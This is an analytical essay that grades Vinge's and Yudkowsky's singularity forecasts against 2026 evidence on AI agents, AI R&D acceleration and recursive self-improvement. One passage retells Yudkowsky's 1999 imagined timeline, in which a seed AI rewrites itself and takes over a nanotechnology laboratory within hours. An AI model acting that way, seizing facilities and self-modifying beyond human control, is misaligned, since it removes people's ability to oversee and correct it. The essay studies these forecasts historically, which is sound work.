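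AI agents also find ordinary work inside AI companies harder than benchmarks. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the systems that run its models, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). The gap widens when *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents can complete with 80% success instead of 50%. An extrapolation from benchmarks gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which implies about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

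That comparison is a little unfair, because the companies weren't necessarily measuring the world's best model. When Naam matches the models, the ratios fall to 33 and 41, which are still very large. He also considers the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible, which would lower the companies' figures, because an agent can't succeed at 80% of its tasks if more than a fifth of them have no solution.

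Models fail some questions that almost anyone can answer. Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, wrote 544 questions that people find easy, starting from ones that some model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right every time across repeated tries and close variants. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The questions target weak spots, so the 86% does not measure how models do on easy questions in general. But a mind that surpasses people in every dimension should not have weak spots that a person can find so easily.

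Superhuman intelligence has not arrived by the 2007 wording, but someone could argue that it has by the 1993 wording, citing the proofs and the wide range of other work that models do well. "Greater-than-human intelligence" more naturally means intelligence that is greater overall, and a system that can't design a useful test or reliably read a picture doesn't have that yet. The case that it has arrived is still much stronger than it would have been even a year ago.

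### Whether AI is speeding up its own progress

AI companies now try to measure whether anything like the runaway that Vinge expected has begun, and their answers conflict.

The highest estimate, from METR's study of Anthropic, is that capabilities there have been advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). AI probably accounts for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly. METR reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

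Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the opposite main finding, "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, as Decrypt (2026) reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later the head of Google DeepMind, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International (2026) in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

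Kavukcuoglu and the safety report can both be right. If each advance is harder to find than the last, as Thorstad argues, AI could be contributing a great deal to its own improvement and still only be keeping progress at its old pace. Even the doubled pace at Anthropic is not runaway self-improvement unless it leads to further speed-ups, and a single doubling can't show that it does.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". The system carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. These are mostly the kind of judgements that METR found models worse at.

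Vinge claimed that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence arrived. In 1993 he wrote that "a month or two (or a day or two)" after the event, we would be in the Posthuman era. If Anthropic's October proof counts as the arrival, 51 days have passed and people still decide what the machines work on. A defender could appeal to Vinge's soft takeoff, but then "shortly" means very little. The easiest way to defend the 2023 deadline is to adopt a less demanding definition of superhuman intelligence, but that makes his claim about the end of the human era look less accurate.

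### The signs of success

Vinge also described signs that the Singularity was approaching. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, and a steadily smaller elite would do the truly productive work. Predictions of "true technological unemployment" would finally come true. Ideas would spread faster, and even the most radical would quickly become commonplace.

Vinge was right that automation would move into higher-level work. His examples in 1993 were symbolic mathematics programs and computer-aided design, which he said removed low-level drudgery. AI systems can now prove theorems and do a few days' research under direction, which is much higher-level work.

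Automation of this kind doesn't necessarily cause unemployment. OpenAI describes researchers who use agents to write code faster and run more experiments, so the same people seem to be getting more done. But an AI company is a poor place to look for technological unemployment, because it is hiring people to build the technology. Vinge's prediction was about whole economies, and he gave no unemployment rate or date that would confirm it. The sign will be clear if large numbers of people can't find any work that machines don't do better and more cheaply. A rise in unemployment of a few percentage points could have many other causes.

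The spread of radical ideas is even harder to measure, but the Singularity is a fair test case. Good published the idea of an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Vinge could still present it to a symposium as a startling possibility in 1993. Google now includes the automation of AI research among the risks it assesses before releasing a model, and OpenAI publicly discusses whether it should pursue rapid recursive self-improvement. The idea has become commonplace, at least in the industry, but it spread slowly, over about sixty years.

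None of these signs is strong evidence for the 2030 date, because they would also appear if AI became extremely useful, took over a lot of skilled work and then improved only gradually. Vinge's signs of failure are more informative, because he described a particular way the Singularity could fail to happen, and we can check whether the world has gone that way.

### The signs of failure

Hardware did not level off in the early 2000s, so the first sign of failure that Vinge named never appeared. By 2003 he was more worried about software.

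In his notes from that year, Vinge named two trends to watch: progress with large software projects, and progress in applying biological ideas to massively parallel computers. If both went badly, people would have enormously powerful machines but be unable to organise the parts into anything superhuman.

He developed this in a talk at the 2005 USENIX conference on computing. Vinge (2005) began by advising his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection. This is odd advice from someone whose own forecast rested on a hardware trend. He recommended working out several scenarios and watching for symptoms of each, and he offered four:

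- **The Machines Stop.** Hardware grows exponentially and then collapses. Civilisation comes to depend on semiconductors in everything, and something such as an electromagnetic pulse destroys them. Vinge thought that software alone was unlikely to cause a complete collapse as long as people used many different programs.
- **Legacy Software Forever.** Hardware growth levels off, either because engineers run out of ideas or because programmers can't manage complexity beyond some limit. Programs become more bloated for less and less benefit, and programmers spend their time digging through old code or reinventing it.
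- **The Technological Singularity.** Hardware keeps improving for long enough to produce humanity's successors.
- **Ubiquitous Law Enforcement.** Hardware improves for at least a few more years, and "spectacular (and malignant)" software makes law enforcement pervasive.

Vinge called the Singularity the most likely of the outcomes that weren't disasters, which is a weaker claim than it sounds. If the three scenarios other than the collapse were the only non-disasters, the most likely of them could have a probability of barely more than a third, and less once disasters are allowed for.

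In his 2007 talk, Vinge imagined that programmers never work out how to "do the software". Projects to exploit the new hardware fail so badly that no amount of money can disguise it. In his example of air traffic control, a human controller occasionally lets two aircraft collide, but a bug in a fully automatic system could send a dozen to the same point at once. Customers then stop wanting faster chips that nobody can use properly, manufacturers slow down, and Moore's law fails without reaching any physical limit. Research on new materials also stagnates, partly because it needs new generations of computers. Simple, regular hardware such as data storage keeps improving longest, which leaves people with superb entertainment and huge databases that they can't exploit.

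Vinge called the early years of this period the "Age of Failed Dreams". He joked that in 2040 nerds in old people's homes would wander about asking where the Singularity was. He also sketched three longer futures without a Singularity: a return to the threat of nuclear war, a peaceful golden age, and a "Wheel of Time" in which civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers. He found the last more plausible than the golden age.

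The world of 2026 looks very little like the Age of Failed Dreams. Large software projects still fail, as they did in 1993, and Vinge suggested no way to measure whether the failures were growing as hardware became more powerful. But the consequences he expected have not appeared. Some researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents, Udinmwen reports, which hardly suggests a loss of interest in computing power. One symptom he listed was that software creation would remain the province of software engineering, but AI now writes most of the code at Google.

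The solution was the one Vinge had named in 2003. Programmers trained neural networks, which are loosely inspired by the brain, instead of learning to write enormous programs that think. The training found a structure that nobody could have written by hand. In 2005 Vinge made a much better prediction about this than any he made about dates. He listed neural nets among the biological methods for which hardware "may be up to the promise", and suggested that programming might become an exercise in training or teaching. He expected the resulting software to waste far more computing power than programmers did in 2005, in ways that would be hard to trace, and he asked whether anyone should trust it with life-critical work.

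### The logarithm rule

Vinge's half-serious rule, Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law, is still worth testing. If it holds and hardware improves at a steady exponential rate, software should improve by the same amount in every period.

Time horizons have not followed this pattern. The longest rose from about one hour in March 2025 to about five in January 2026 and 27 in November 2026, a gain of four hours in the first ten months and 22 in the next ten. The uncertainties are large, and METR changed its tasks between the last two measurements. But the new tasks were harder, so the change is unlikely to explain a fivefold difference.

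Other measures fit the rule quite well. The rule predicts a steady rise, and Google's internal capability index has risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. The same progress can look exponential when measured in hours and linear when measured in index points. Since Vinge never defined "effectiveness", the rule can't be confirmed or refuted until somebody chooses a unit. His forecast depends on whether AI gets good enough at research to replace the people doing it, which no index measures directly.

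Software has also improved independently of hardware, which the rule doesn't account for. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a given level of performance needs only a sixth as much computation after twelve months. A sixfold gain is about 2.6 doublings, while hardware that doubles every 18 months supplies 0.67 doublings a year. On this estimate, better algorithms contribute almost four times as much as better hardware. Even if the rule were true, software, which Vinge feared would hold progress back, would be moving AI up the logarithmic curve faster than hardware.

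### What would settle the 2030 limit

Vinge's upper limit is the end of 2030, a little over four years from now. Extending current trends gives little indication of whether he will be right, because the result depends heavily on the starting point and growth rate. The table projects time horizons 49 months from December 2026, counting 2,000 hours as a working year. The slower rate is roughly the one Cotra gives for 2019 to 2025.

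| Starting point | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 27 hours (METR's checkable tasks, 50% success) | About 170 working years | About 1.7 working years |
| 12 minutes (OpenAI's internal tasks, 80% success) | About 1.25 working years | About 26 hours |

A system at the bottom right-hand figure would be a useful assistant, while one at the top left-hand figure could do a large team's work for years, provided that a computer could check the result. The low figures may be too high, since Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend implied. A long horizon wouldn't settle the matter by itself, because a machine could complete a century of checkable work and still be poor at deciding what was worth doing.

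A better test would cover the work that people still reserve for themselves. Before 2030, somebody independent of the AI companies could choose a broad set of intellectual tasks, including ones without checkable answers, such as picking a research direction or judging an argument. Expert judges would compare the results with those of the best people in each field, without knowing which were which. If one system won consistently across the whole set, Vinge's forecast would be correct under the 1993 wording. Under the 2007 wording, the system would also have to win at every kind of creative work and have none of the kinds of weaknesses that Kelly and colleagues looked for. Because Vinge allowed for other routes, a person with a brain implant or a network of people and machines could take the same test.

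The runaway would require separate evidence, such as a laboratory taking people out of its research altogether and still progressing at the same pace or faster. Machines would then be improving machines in the way Good described. OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher is a useful early check, but the system is supposed to work under human supervision, so OpenAI could reach the target without meeting this condition. Outsiders would also need to see the data, and they mostly could not in METR's study of Anthropic.

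Vinge's forecast will have failed if no system has passed such a test by 31 December 2030 and there has been no catastrophe on the scale of a nuclear war. The condition he added in 2018, that superhuman intelligence be possible at all, should not change that verdict. If a system passed in 2032, his forecast would be off by two years, which would still be impressive for a forecast made 37 years before its deadline.

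## Yudkowsky's calculation of a singularity in 2021

Vinge never showed how he got from the hardware trend to his dates. Yudkowsky came closer to doing so in his essay *Staring into the Singularity*, which he announced on the Extropians mailing list on 18 November 1996 (Yudkowsky, 1996). He kept revising it, and version 1.2.5 dates from May 2001 (Yudkowsky, 2001). In *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, the blogger Laurel Papworth (2005) copied out the essay's opening, which ends with the year 2021.

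### The doubling series

Yudkowsky started from the observation that computing speed doubles every two years. Engineers produce each doubling, so it would be more exact to say that speed doubles with every two years of their work. Now suppose the engineers are AIs running on the computers they design. When computers become twice as fast, the AIs think twice as fast. The next doubling still takes them two years of work as they experience it (two "subjective" years), but only one year passes on the calendar. The doubling after that takes six months, and the next takes three:

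2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Each term covers half of the time left before the four-year mark, so the total approaches four years without passing it. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, and in the calculation computing speed becomes infinite at its end. In *Nanotechnology*, a letter from the same month, Yudkowsky used a doubling time of 18 months, which shortens the total to three years.

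After *n* doublings the machines are 2ⁿ times as fast and 4/2ⁿ years remain. After ten doublings they are about a thousand times as fast, with a day and a half left. After twenty they are a million times as fast, with two minutes left, and the AIs have one minute to design, manufacture and install the next generation of chips. Real machines can't keep doubling in speed forever, because every component takes some time to switch and no signal travels faster than light. But a defender of the argument doesn't need infinite speed, since a million-fold speed-up in four years would be enough for a singularity in Vinge's sense, provided that faster thinking led to better minds.

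### Where 2021 comes from

The series begins when AIs reach human equivalence but doesn't date that point, so Yudkowsky needed a separate estimate of hardware parity, like Moravec's, to get a calendar year. He wrote that, given current computing speeds, the current doubling time and the raw processing power of the brain, "the numbers match in: 2021". He gave no values for computing speeds or the brain's processing power. The passage includes a doubling time of two years, but he may have used 18 months, the figure he gave in August 2001.

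The missing numbers fit into a simple formula:

year of parity = starting year + doubling time × log₂(brain's speed ÷ computer's speed)

If Yudkowsky started from 2001 and assumed that computer speed doubles every 18 months, it would double about 13 times by 2021, so he must have thought the brain was about 10,000 times as fast as his starting computer. Moravec's estimate for the brain, 100 trillion operations per second, would fit a starting computer that performs 10 billion. Five of the 2 GHz chips coming onto the market in 2001 could do that, at one operation per cycle. But a brain a thousand times faster than Moravec's estimate and a supercomputer a thousand times faster than those five chips combined would give the same year. If speed doubled every two years instead, the brain would be only about 1,000 times as fast as the starting computer. These are all reconstructions, and the published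 year isn't enough to determine which is right.

It is easier to work out how far 2021 would move if the estimate of the brain were wrong.

| Brain's true power, compared with the estimate | Parity with 18-month doublings | Parity with two-year doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times lower | 2006 | 2001 |
| 10 times lower | 2016 | 2014 |
| As estimated | 2021 | 2021 |
| 10 times higher | 2026 | 2028 |
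| 1,000 times higher | 2036 | 2041 |

Yudkowsky expected the first step toward the singularity to be a "seed AI", a program that starts out less able than people and improves its own design. In *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he wrote that even a crude seed AI might need a hundred times the computing power of a brain, because nobody knew how the brain wires itself. If programmers were more efficient than the process that wires the brain, a tenth of a brain's power might be enough. With computing power doubling every 18 months, these two cases give dates from 2016 to 2031, but he gave only 2021, with no margin of error.

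Yudkowsky also left unclear what would happen in 2021. AI Impacts takes it as the year of the singularity, and his next sentence, "But personally, I'd like to do it sooner", suggests he did too. Read literally, though, his calculation has hardware matching the brain in 2021, and the series would then take another four years, putting the singularity in 2025. Somebody would also have to write the software. In September 1998 Yudkowsky said that with a brain's worth of computing power and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a superhuman intelligence within five years. If that work began only when hardware matched the brain, it could add up to five more years, which the essay's calculation does not include.

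### From 2035 to 2021

AI Impacts lists the calculation under 1996, the year of the first version, but Yudkowsky almost certainly added 2021 later. When Hanson quoted the essay in September 1998, it predicted that computers would reach human equivalence "at around 2035" and that computing power would go to infinity four years after that. AI Impacts found 2021 in version 1.2.5, so Yudkowsky changed the date between September 1998 and May 2001. The forecast singularity was therefore about 20 years away, instead of nearly 40.

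The earlier estimate of 2035 may not have been Yudkowsky's own. In a letter published in *Dr. Dobb's Journal*, a programming magazine, in March 2000, Yudkowsky described 2035 as the most famous result of matching Moore's law to the brain's processing power. By then he thought it was obsolete "on both counts". AI Impacts also lists a 1993 forecast of 2035 by someone named Eder, who reached it from hardware and, separately, from human population growth.

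In January 2001 Jim Fehlinger, another member of the mailing list, teased Yudkowsky about his changing dates for the Singularity, which Fehlinger remembered as 2035, then 2025, and most recently 2008. The text that Hanson quoted confirms the 2035 date. The source of the 2025 date is less clear. Yudkowsky had proposed the title "History Ends In 2025, If We're Smart Enough" for a pamphlet in November 1996, but that was before the text with the 2035 date. Fehlinger may have read a version that printed 2025, or he may have read one that printed 2021 and added the four years himself.

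Yudkowsky gave several reasons for the shift, one of which concerned the hardware calculation. Neurons fire only about 200 times per second, so he thought the brain needs huge numbers of them mainly to do in parallel what a fast chip can do in sequence. He said a spreadsheet running on a 200 Hz processor would need massive parallel power too. He had therefore cut his estimate of the computing power needed for human-level intelligence by "three or four orders of magnitude".

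At 18 months per doubling, a thousandfold cut moves parity 15 years earlier, from 2035 to 2020. That is so close to 2021 that the same argument may well explain the new figure, although Yudkowsky was explaining his move to 2008 and didn't mention 2021. If the cut was ten-thousandfold, parity moves 20 years earlier, to 2015. The argument for the cut was about neurons and relied on no new measurement.

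### The reader who calculated 2004

On 16 August 2001 a list member, Hixson (2001), reported in *The Dazzle Effect* that he had reread the essay and calculated a date. He assumed that computing speed was doubling every 18 months as of March that year and that each doubling would take half as long as the one before. The doubling times then add up to three years, so he concluded that the curve "goes vertical" in March 2004.

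Yudkowsky answered the same day that the series was "a metaphor, not a projection", and that it would start only once human-equivalent AI researchers were running on existing chips. No such researchers existed, so computing power simply kept doubling every 18 months. If they did exist, he expected the curve to go vertical after a couple of weeks, because the AI could improve its software and take over more hardware without waiting for faster chips.

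Hixson was plainly mistaken to count from 2001. Yudkowsky wasn't inventing an excuse when he called the series a metaphor, since he had told Hanson in 1998 that it illustrated positive feedback and that the assumption of endless doubling "is not justified". He also called it a "least-case argument", meaning that it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any improvement in the quality of thought, all of which he expected to speed things up.

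But Yudkowsky didn't withdraw or even mention the 2021 date in his reply to Hixson. The date doesn't depend on the series, because he got it by extending the ordinary hardware trend to the level of the brain. A reader could reject the idea that AIs would speed up their own research and still arrive at 2021.

### Harder ideas and slow factories

The series depends on the claim that doubling thinking speed doubles the rate of progress. Hanson challenged this from the start, suggesting in 1996 that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky replied that a "recursive Moore's Law" could outpace any task, no matter how its difficulty grew. Hanson (1996) answered that computer power isn't the same as smartness, and that the claim about subjective years needed an argument.

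Yudkowsky's reply was mathematically wrong. If each doubling takes twice as much research as the last, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling still takes two calendar years. But real semiconductor research has become harder much more slowly than that. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold fall in its productivity over 43 years, or about 21 doublings at two years each, so each doubling needed roughly 14% more research than the one before. At that rate, each doubling in the series would take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the total would rise from four years to about 4.7. Research getting harder at its past rate therefore hardly damages the argument.

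The time needed for factories and experiments weakens the calculation much more. If building production lines and testing chips takes six months of each two-year cycle, and faster thinking can't shorten that time, the first doubling still takes two years and the second takes 15 months, but later ones never take less than six months. After ten years the machines would be about 16,000 times as fast as at the start, compared with 32 times at the old pace. This is still exponential growth, with a shorter doubling time, so speed never becomes infinite.

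Hanson also objected in 1998 that the number of people working on computer hardware had grown without a proportional fall in the doubling time, and that nobody would expect twice as many researchers to halve it. This objection applies to the essay as he quoted it, which added human-equivalent computers to the world's population. It is weaker if the researchers are faster rather than more numerous, because a hundred people who think and act a hundred times faster can do in a year what a hundred ordinary people do in a century, which ten thousand ordinary people can't necessarily do.

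That comparison comes from Yudkowsky's (2008) *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from his long debate with Hanson that distinguishes engineers who use computers from engineers who run on them. Hal Finney (1996) had pointed out on the mailing list that chip designers already depended on ever-faster computers, so the feedback had begun and was producing only ordinary exponential growth. Yudkowsky answered with a thought experiment in which Intel's engineers had to work with ten-year-old computers. He guessed that the doubling time might rise from 18 months to 19. A commenter objected that nobody could simulate a modern chip on such machines, and Yudkowsky replied that Intel would link many of them together. He admitted that he didn't work at Intel and was guessing.

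If the engineers were themselves software, chips from six doublings in the future would make them work 64 times as fast. Yudkowsky wrote this stronger feedback as an equation, in which *t* is calendar time and *y* is the total time that the researchers have experienced:

dy/dt = eʸ, which gives y = −ln(C − t)

The left side is how fast time passes for the researchers relative to the calendar, and the right side is computer speed, which grows exponentially with the research done. As *t* approaches the constant *C*, *y* goes to infinity. With a two-year doubling time, this takes about 2.9 years instead of the four in the series, because the researchers benefit from each small improvement immediately rather than waiting for a full doubling.

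Yudkowsky was far more careful about his assumptions here than in the essay. He supposed that the whole economy ran on the chips, that robots provided hands and sensors that sped up at the same rate, and that the chips hadn't reached physical limits. He said that if hands and sensors were the bottleneck, the calculation should use their rate of improvement instead. He also considered a ten-year halt in chip progress. Researchers already running 64 times as fast would get through it in about eight weeks. This is a good reply to the objection that a pause in Moore's law would end the process, but it doesn't cover factories that run at ordinary speed.

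Yudkowsky said that none of this was really going to happen, and that it missed the interesting part of the problem because it dealt with faster minds rather than smarter ones. In 2008 he also rejected the method behind the 2021 date, calling Moore's law "a red herring" and saying he didn't think anyone could use it to forecast when AI would arrive.

### Grading 2021

No greater-than-human intelligence existed by the end of 2021, so the date was wrong as a forecast of the Singularity. Adding four years for the series gives 2025, which has also passed without one.

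The forecast does better as a prediction of hardware parity. The largest supercomputers had matched the brain's computing power by 2010 if Moravec's estimate is right, and reaching a threshold a hundred times higher would have taken only another ten years at 18 months per doubling. But Yudkowsky specified neither the brain's power nor the type of computer, so no one can say whether his date was within a year of correct or ten years off. The four-year series can't be judged yet either, because it begins only when AIs can replace human chip researchers, and people still direct the research.

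Yudkowsky himself expected the singularity before 2021, so his own estimate was less accurate than the date he published. In January 2001, months before version 1.2.5, he told Fehlinger that his range went up to 2020 and that 2025 now seemed "ridiculously far beyond" the expected date. That October he described his estimate as a curve that had fallen below 5% by 2020. He regarded 2021 as roughly when the hardware trend would produce a singularity if nobody tried to bring it about sooner, which he intended to do.

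## Yudkowsky's target dates of 2005, 2008 and 2010

In September 1999, ten days before Yudkowsky turned 20, someone on a transhumanist mailing list asked where he got his 2020 date for AI. Yudkowsky replied that this was how long he thought AI researchers would take "to think their way out of a cardboard box" if he wasn't running things. He said he would like to have it done by 2005.

Yudkowsky labelled the 2020 date "CRNS" (Current Rate No Singularity), meaning the year a technology would arrive if progress continued at its present pace and nobody intervened. The 2005 date was only a wish. Over the next two years, the dates he expected moved closer to the dates he wanted until they nearly matched, so a fair grade depends on distinguishing between them.

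Seven weeks later, Yudkowsky (1999) set out a detailed "hoped-for timeline" in *The next 100 months*. Nothing much happens in it until July 2007. When a reader teased him about this, he explained that he meant no technology powerful enough to disturb the world order. The Singularity Institute, which did not exist when he wrote this, then announces that it is testing an AI and books the world's spare computing power, which people by then donate to a good cause on the eighth of every month. The seed AI starts running on 8 January 2008. At 9 a.m. Eastern time it begins to rewrite itself wholesale, and an hour later it takes over a small nanotechnology laboratory in the Institute's basement. By 11 a.m. microscopic machines are copying themselves throughout the atmosphere, and the Singularity arrives at 2 p.m.

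It would be unreasonable to judge the timeline to the hour, since Yudkowsky was describing how he thought people ought to run things. But it has no milestones before July 2007. If the last stage takes five hours and nothing visible comes before it, an observer in 2005 could not tell a project on schedule from one making no progress.

### The Plan to Singularity

Yudkowsky published *The Plan to Singularity* (2000) on 1 January 2000. In *SITE* (2000), the message announcing it, he wrote, "Assuming we get started soon, the target date is 2010." He added in the plan that 2005 would be preferable and that the target was "not the most likely date". He called the plan an "interventionist timeline" because he was describing how to change the future, not where it was heading.

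The plan had four main steps:

1. Volunteers build open-source AI tools, much as volunteers had built the Linux operating system. The main ones were Aicore, a general architecture for AI programs, and Flare, a new programming language. Yudkowsky thought a mind was too complex for any one project with realistic funding, so he wanted each good idea to attract more programmers instead of using up the few he had.
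2. An AI industry grows up around the tools. Businesses use them for dull work, first to find bugs and later to make software cheaper to write. He put information technology at half of all capital spending in the United States, so there was plenty of money to save. Companies would then improve the tools for profit, and their computers would generate improvements that everyone could share.
3. The Singularity Institute, a new nonprofit, pays for a final project to build a seed AI and run it on rented supercomputers. Yudkowsky had previously wanted to run it across the internet, but he dropped the idea because it made a tempting target for regulators and protesters.
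4. The seed AI redesigns itself, uses the extra intelligence to redesign itself again, and carries on past the human level. The plan stops there, because the AI would then decide what to do next.

The industry step has held up best. Yudkowsky called source code "the natural domain of AI" and complained that investors kept falling for promises to replace human experts. AI has since become a standard tool for programmers, but about two decades later than his timeline required. Large companies built it by training neural networks, whereas he had expected volunteers to write an architecture by hand.

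The open-source step had a much weaker starting point. Yudkowsky considered the best existing seed AI to be Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that had done well at game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky thought matching Eurisko would be enough for the early stages. Eurisko's source code wasn't available, so his volunteers would have begun by trying to reproduce abilities that AI had shown almost twenty years before.

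Yudkowsky guessed that the Institute needed about $100,000 to start and $300,000 to be sure of surviving for three years. That would pay for one developer to work on Flare and for Yudkowsky to work on Aicore. He admitted that two programmers were unlikely to bring about the Singularity, and that even a couple of dozen staff might not manage it by 2005 or 2010. In another statement, he said he would have a reasonable chance of reaching the Singularity in 2005 if someone gave him $100 million a year, a thousand times what he was budgeting for. Nobody gave him that money, so that forecast can't be graded.

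The plan lasted eight months. The Singularity Institute was operating by July 2000, and on 1 September Yudkowsky marked large parts of the document obsolete, according to Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In January he had argued that a private effort probably couldn't go fast enough to meet the deadline. Now a private team would design the seed AI in three stages, and the industry might not be needed. He attributed the change to a better understanding of seed AI, described in a new version of his design document, *Coding a Transhuman AI*. That may have been a real advance, but no working program supported it. Although he had dropped the part of the plan that was supposed to make 2010 achievable, the next date he set was earlier than 2010.

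### The nanotechnology deadline

Yudkowsky chose 2010 because he feared nanotechnology, not because he thought AI would be ready by then. He used "nanotechnology" to mean machines that assemble things atom by atom, including copies of themselves, an idea the American engineer Eric Drexler had popularised in the 1980s. Yudkowsky expected it to lead quickly to a war that could kill everyone, and he wanted a superhuman AI in place first.

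He explained the reasoning in an appendix called "Navigation", his word for choosing between possible futures instead of predicting one. In its simplest form, the navigator gives every future a probability and a value, multiplies them, and picks the action with the highest total. In his example, one action leads to a nanotechnological war with a probability of 30% and to the Singularity with a probability of 50%. A more cautious action leads to war with a probability of 20% and to the Singularity with a probability of 45%. He didn't assign values, but suppose that the war is as bad as the Singularity is good, and that anything else counts as zero:

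first action: 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20

cautious action: 0.45 − 0.20 = 0.25

The cautious action is the better choice even though it makes the Singularity less likely. Yudkowsky said he had never done the arithmetic for a real decision, and that getting the relative sizes roughly right was enough. But the example shows why he could sensibly aim at a date he didn't expect to meet, since an effort with a small chance of success is worth making if it lowers the chance of disaster enough.

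To find out which technologies could arrive first, Yudkowsky compared when each would arrive at the current rate of progress if none of the others had arrived yet. He put nanotechnology at 2010, AI at 2020 and uploading, which means copying a human mind into a computer, at 2040. AI would therefore arrive ten years after nanotechnology unless someone sped up its development.

To finish by 2010, researchers would have to fit twenty years of progress into ten, which means working twice as fast. To finish by 2005, they would have to work four times as fast. Uploading would also need a fourfold speed-up to be ready by 2010, which Yudkowsky called "basically impossible". He thought AI was different because it was easy to invest in and relatively easy to accelerate. His model was the World Wide Web, which had grown at what people then called "Internet time". The comparison is poor because nobody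 knew how to make a mind, whereas the web spread quickly because people already knew how to make web pages.

His nanotechnology dates were more precise than his AI dates. In an essay last updated in 1999, he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive "no later than 2010". The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In that passage, Yudkowsky pointed out that machines could already make any DNA sequence to order and that special microscopes could place single atoms. He thought 100K of information from the future would be enough to specify a protein that could build the rest "overnight". This argument shows that the missing information might be short, but not that anyone was close to finding it.

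In the appendix, he started from a 1995 magazine article's report that Drexler predicted nanotechnology for 2015, and adjusted for progress since the article. He gave nanotechnology a 95% chance of arriving between 2002 and 2020, a 65% chance of arriving between 2007 and 2015, and even odds of arriving by 2012. He then moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier because of reported breakthroughs and announcements of massive investment.

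Nobody had built a self-copying assembler by 2010, or by the end of 2020. Garfinkel lists this forecast among Yudkowsky's fairly clear-cut failures, and it is hard to disagree. People did invest in nanotechnology, but much of the work under that name was on new materials and very small components, which needn't lead to assemblers.

Yudkowsky gave less support for his claim that war would follow than for his dates. He expected powerful organisations to develop nanotechnological weapons as fast as they could, keep them from everyone else and use them for blackmail or attack. He thought that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanotechnological weapons would lack them. He also expected weapons to come before medical uses, because machines that work inside a human body are much harder to make. But he admitted that he found the descent into chaos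 hard to picture. He couldn't find any account of the stages nanotechnology would pass through or how long each would take.

Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that nanotechnology would arrive before AI. He wanted people to have already designed survival stations in space, so that some of humanity would live through a war. He also wanted a "brute-force" seed AI designed in advance for the enormously powerful computers that nanotechnology would make possible. It could make up for its stupidity by searching through more options. No assemblers appeared, so nobody has tested these plans, and the reason for hurrying to finish by 2010 turned out to be mistaken.

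### Four reasons for 2008

In January 2001 Yudkowsky mentioned on the mailing list that he had moved his date for the Singularity from 2025 to 2008. He didn't describe 2008 as a target. Fehlinger (2001) asked in *What's in store for 2008?* whether Yudkowsky was counting on a software breakthrough or a big change in hardware. Fehlinger expected the computers of 2008 to be too crude to match biological intelligence, even if all of them were linked together. He was right, although he overestimated chip speeds, which he expected to reach 10 GHz and which stalled at less than half of that.

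Yudkowsky answered with four reasons. He put most weight on having "figured out how to build the darn thing myself" on a Beowulf network, a cluster of ordinary computers. Before that, he had imagined the whole human race pooling its computers and programming skill.

Samantha Atkins, another list member, asked "Where is the beef?" and wanted to see the design, the project plan, the funding and the staff. Yudkowsky replied that he had only said he *thought* he knew how to do it, not that he had written it down. The Institute still had to get tax-exempt status, work out the design in enough detail for engineers to start on it, raise money, and find the engineers. The new date left seven years for all the work, and the strongest reason for choosing it was an idea that nobody else could examine.

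He also cited his cut of three or four orders of magnitude in the computing power needed for human-level intelligence. In his reply to Atkins he mentioned the old figure, 10¹⁷ operations per second, which he had expected computers to reach in 2025. With computing power doubling every 18 months, the cut moves that date as follows:

1,000 times less power: 10 doublings, or 15 years earlier, gives 2010

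10,000 times less power: 13.3 doublings, or 20 years earlier, gives 2005

The middle of that range is between 2007 and 2008. Yudkowsky listed the cut as a secondary reason and didn't show this calculation, so the match may be a coincidence. But the cut alone is large enough to account for the move from 2025 to 2008.

Yudkowsky justified the cut by arguing that slow neurons have to work in huge numbers, but a figure in operations per second already accounts for speed. The cut works only if a faster machine could skip at least 999 in every 1,000 of the brain's operations, and the slowness of neurons doesn't show that it could. When Atkins asked for evidence and peer review, Yudkowsky said that he simply had to pick the best argument available and make his best guess. His new figure of 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ wasn't absurdly low, since it covered the same range as Moravec's estimates from the mid-1980s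 and the 1990s. Yet Garfinkel notes that huge amounts of computing power and data have been central to recent progress in AI. Yudkowsky didn't find a design that needs far less of them, though one may exist.

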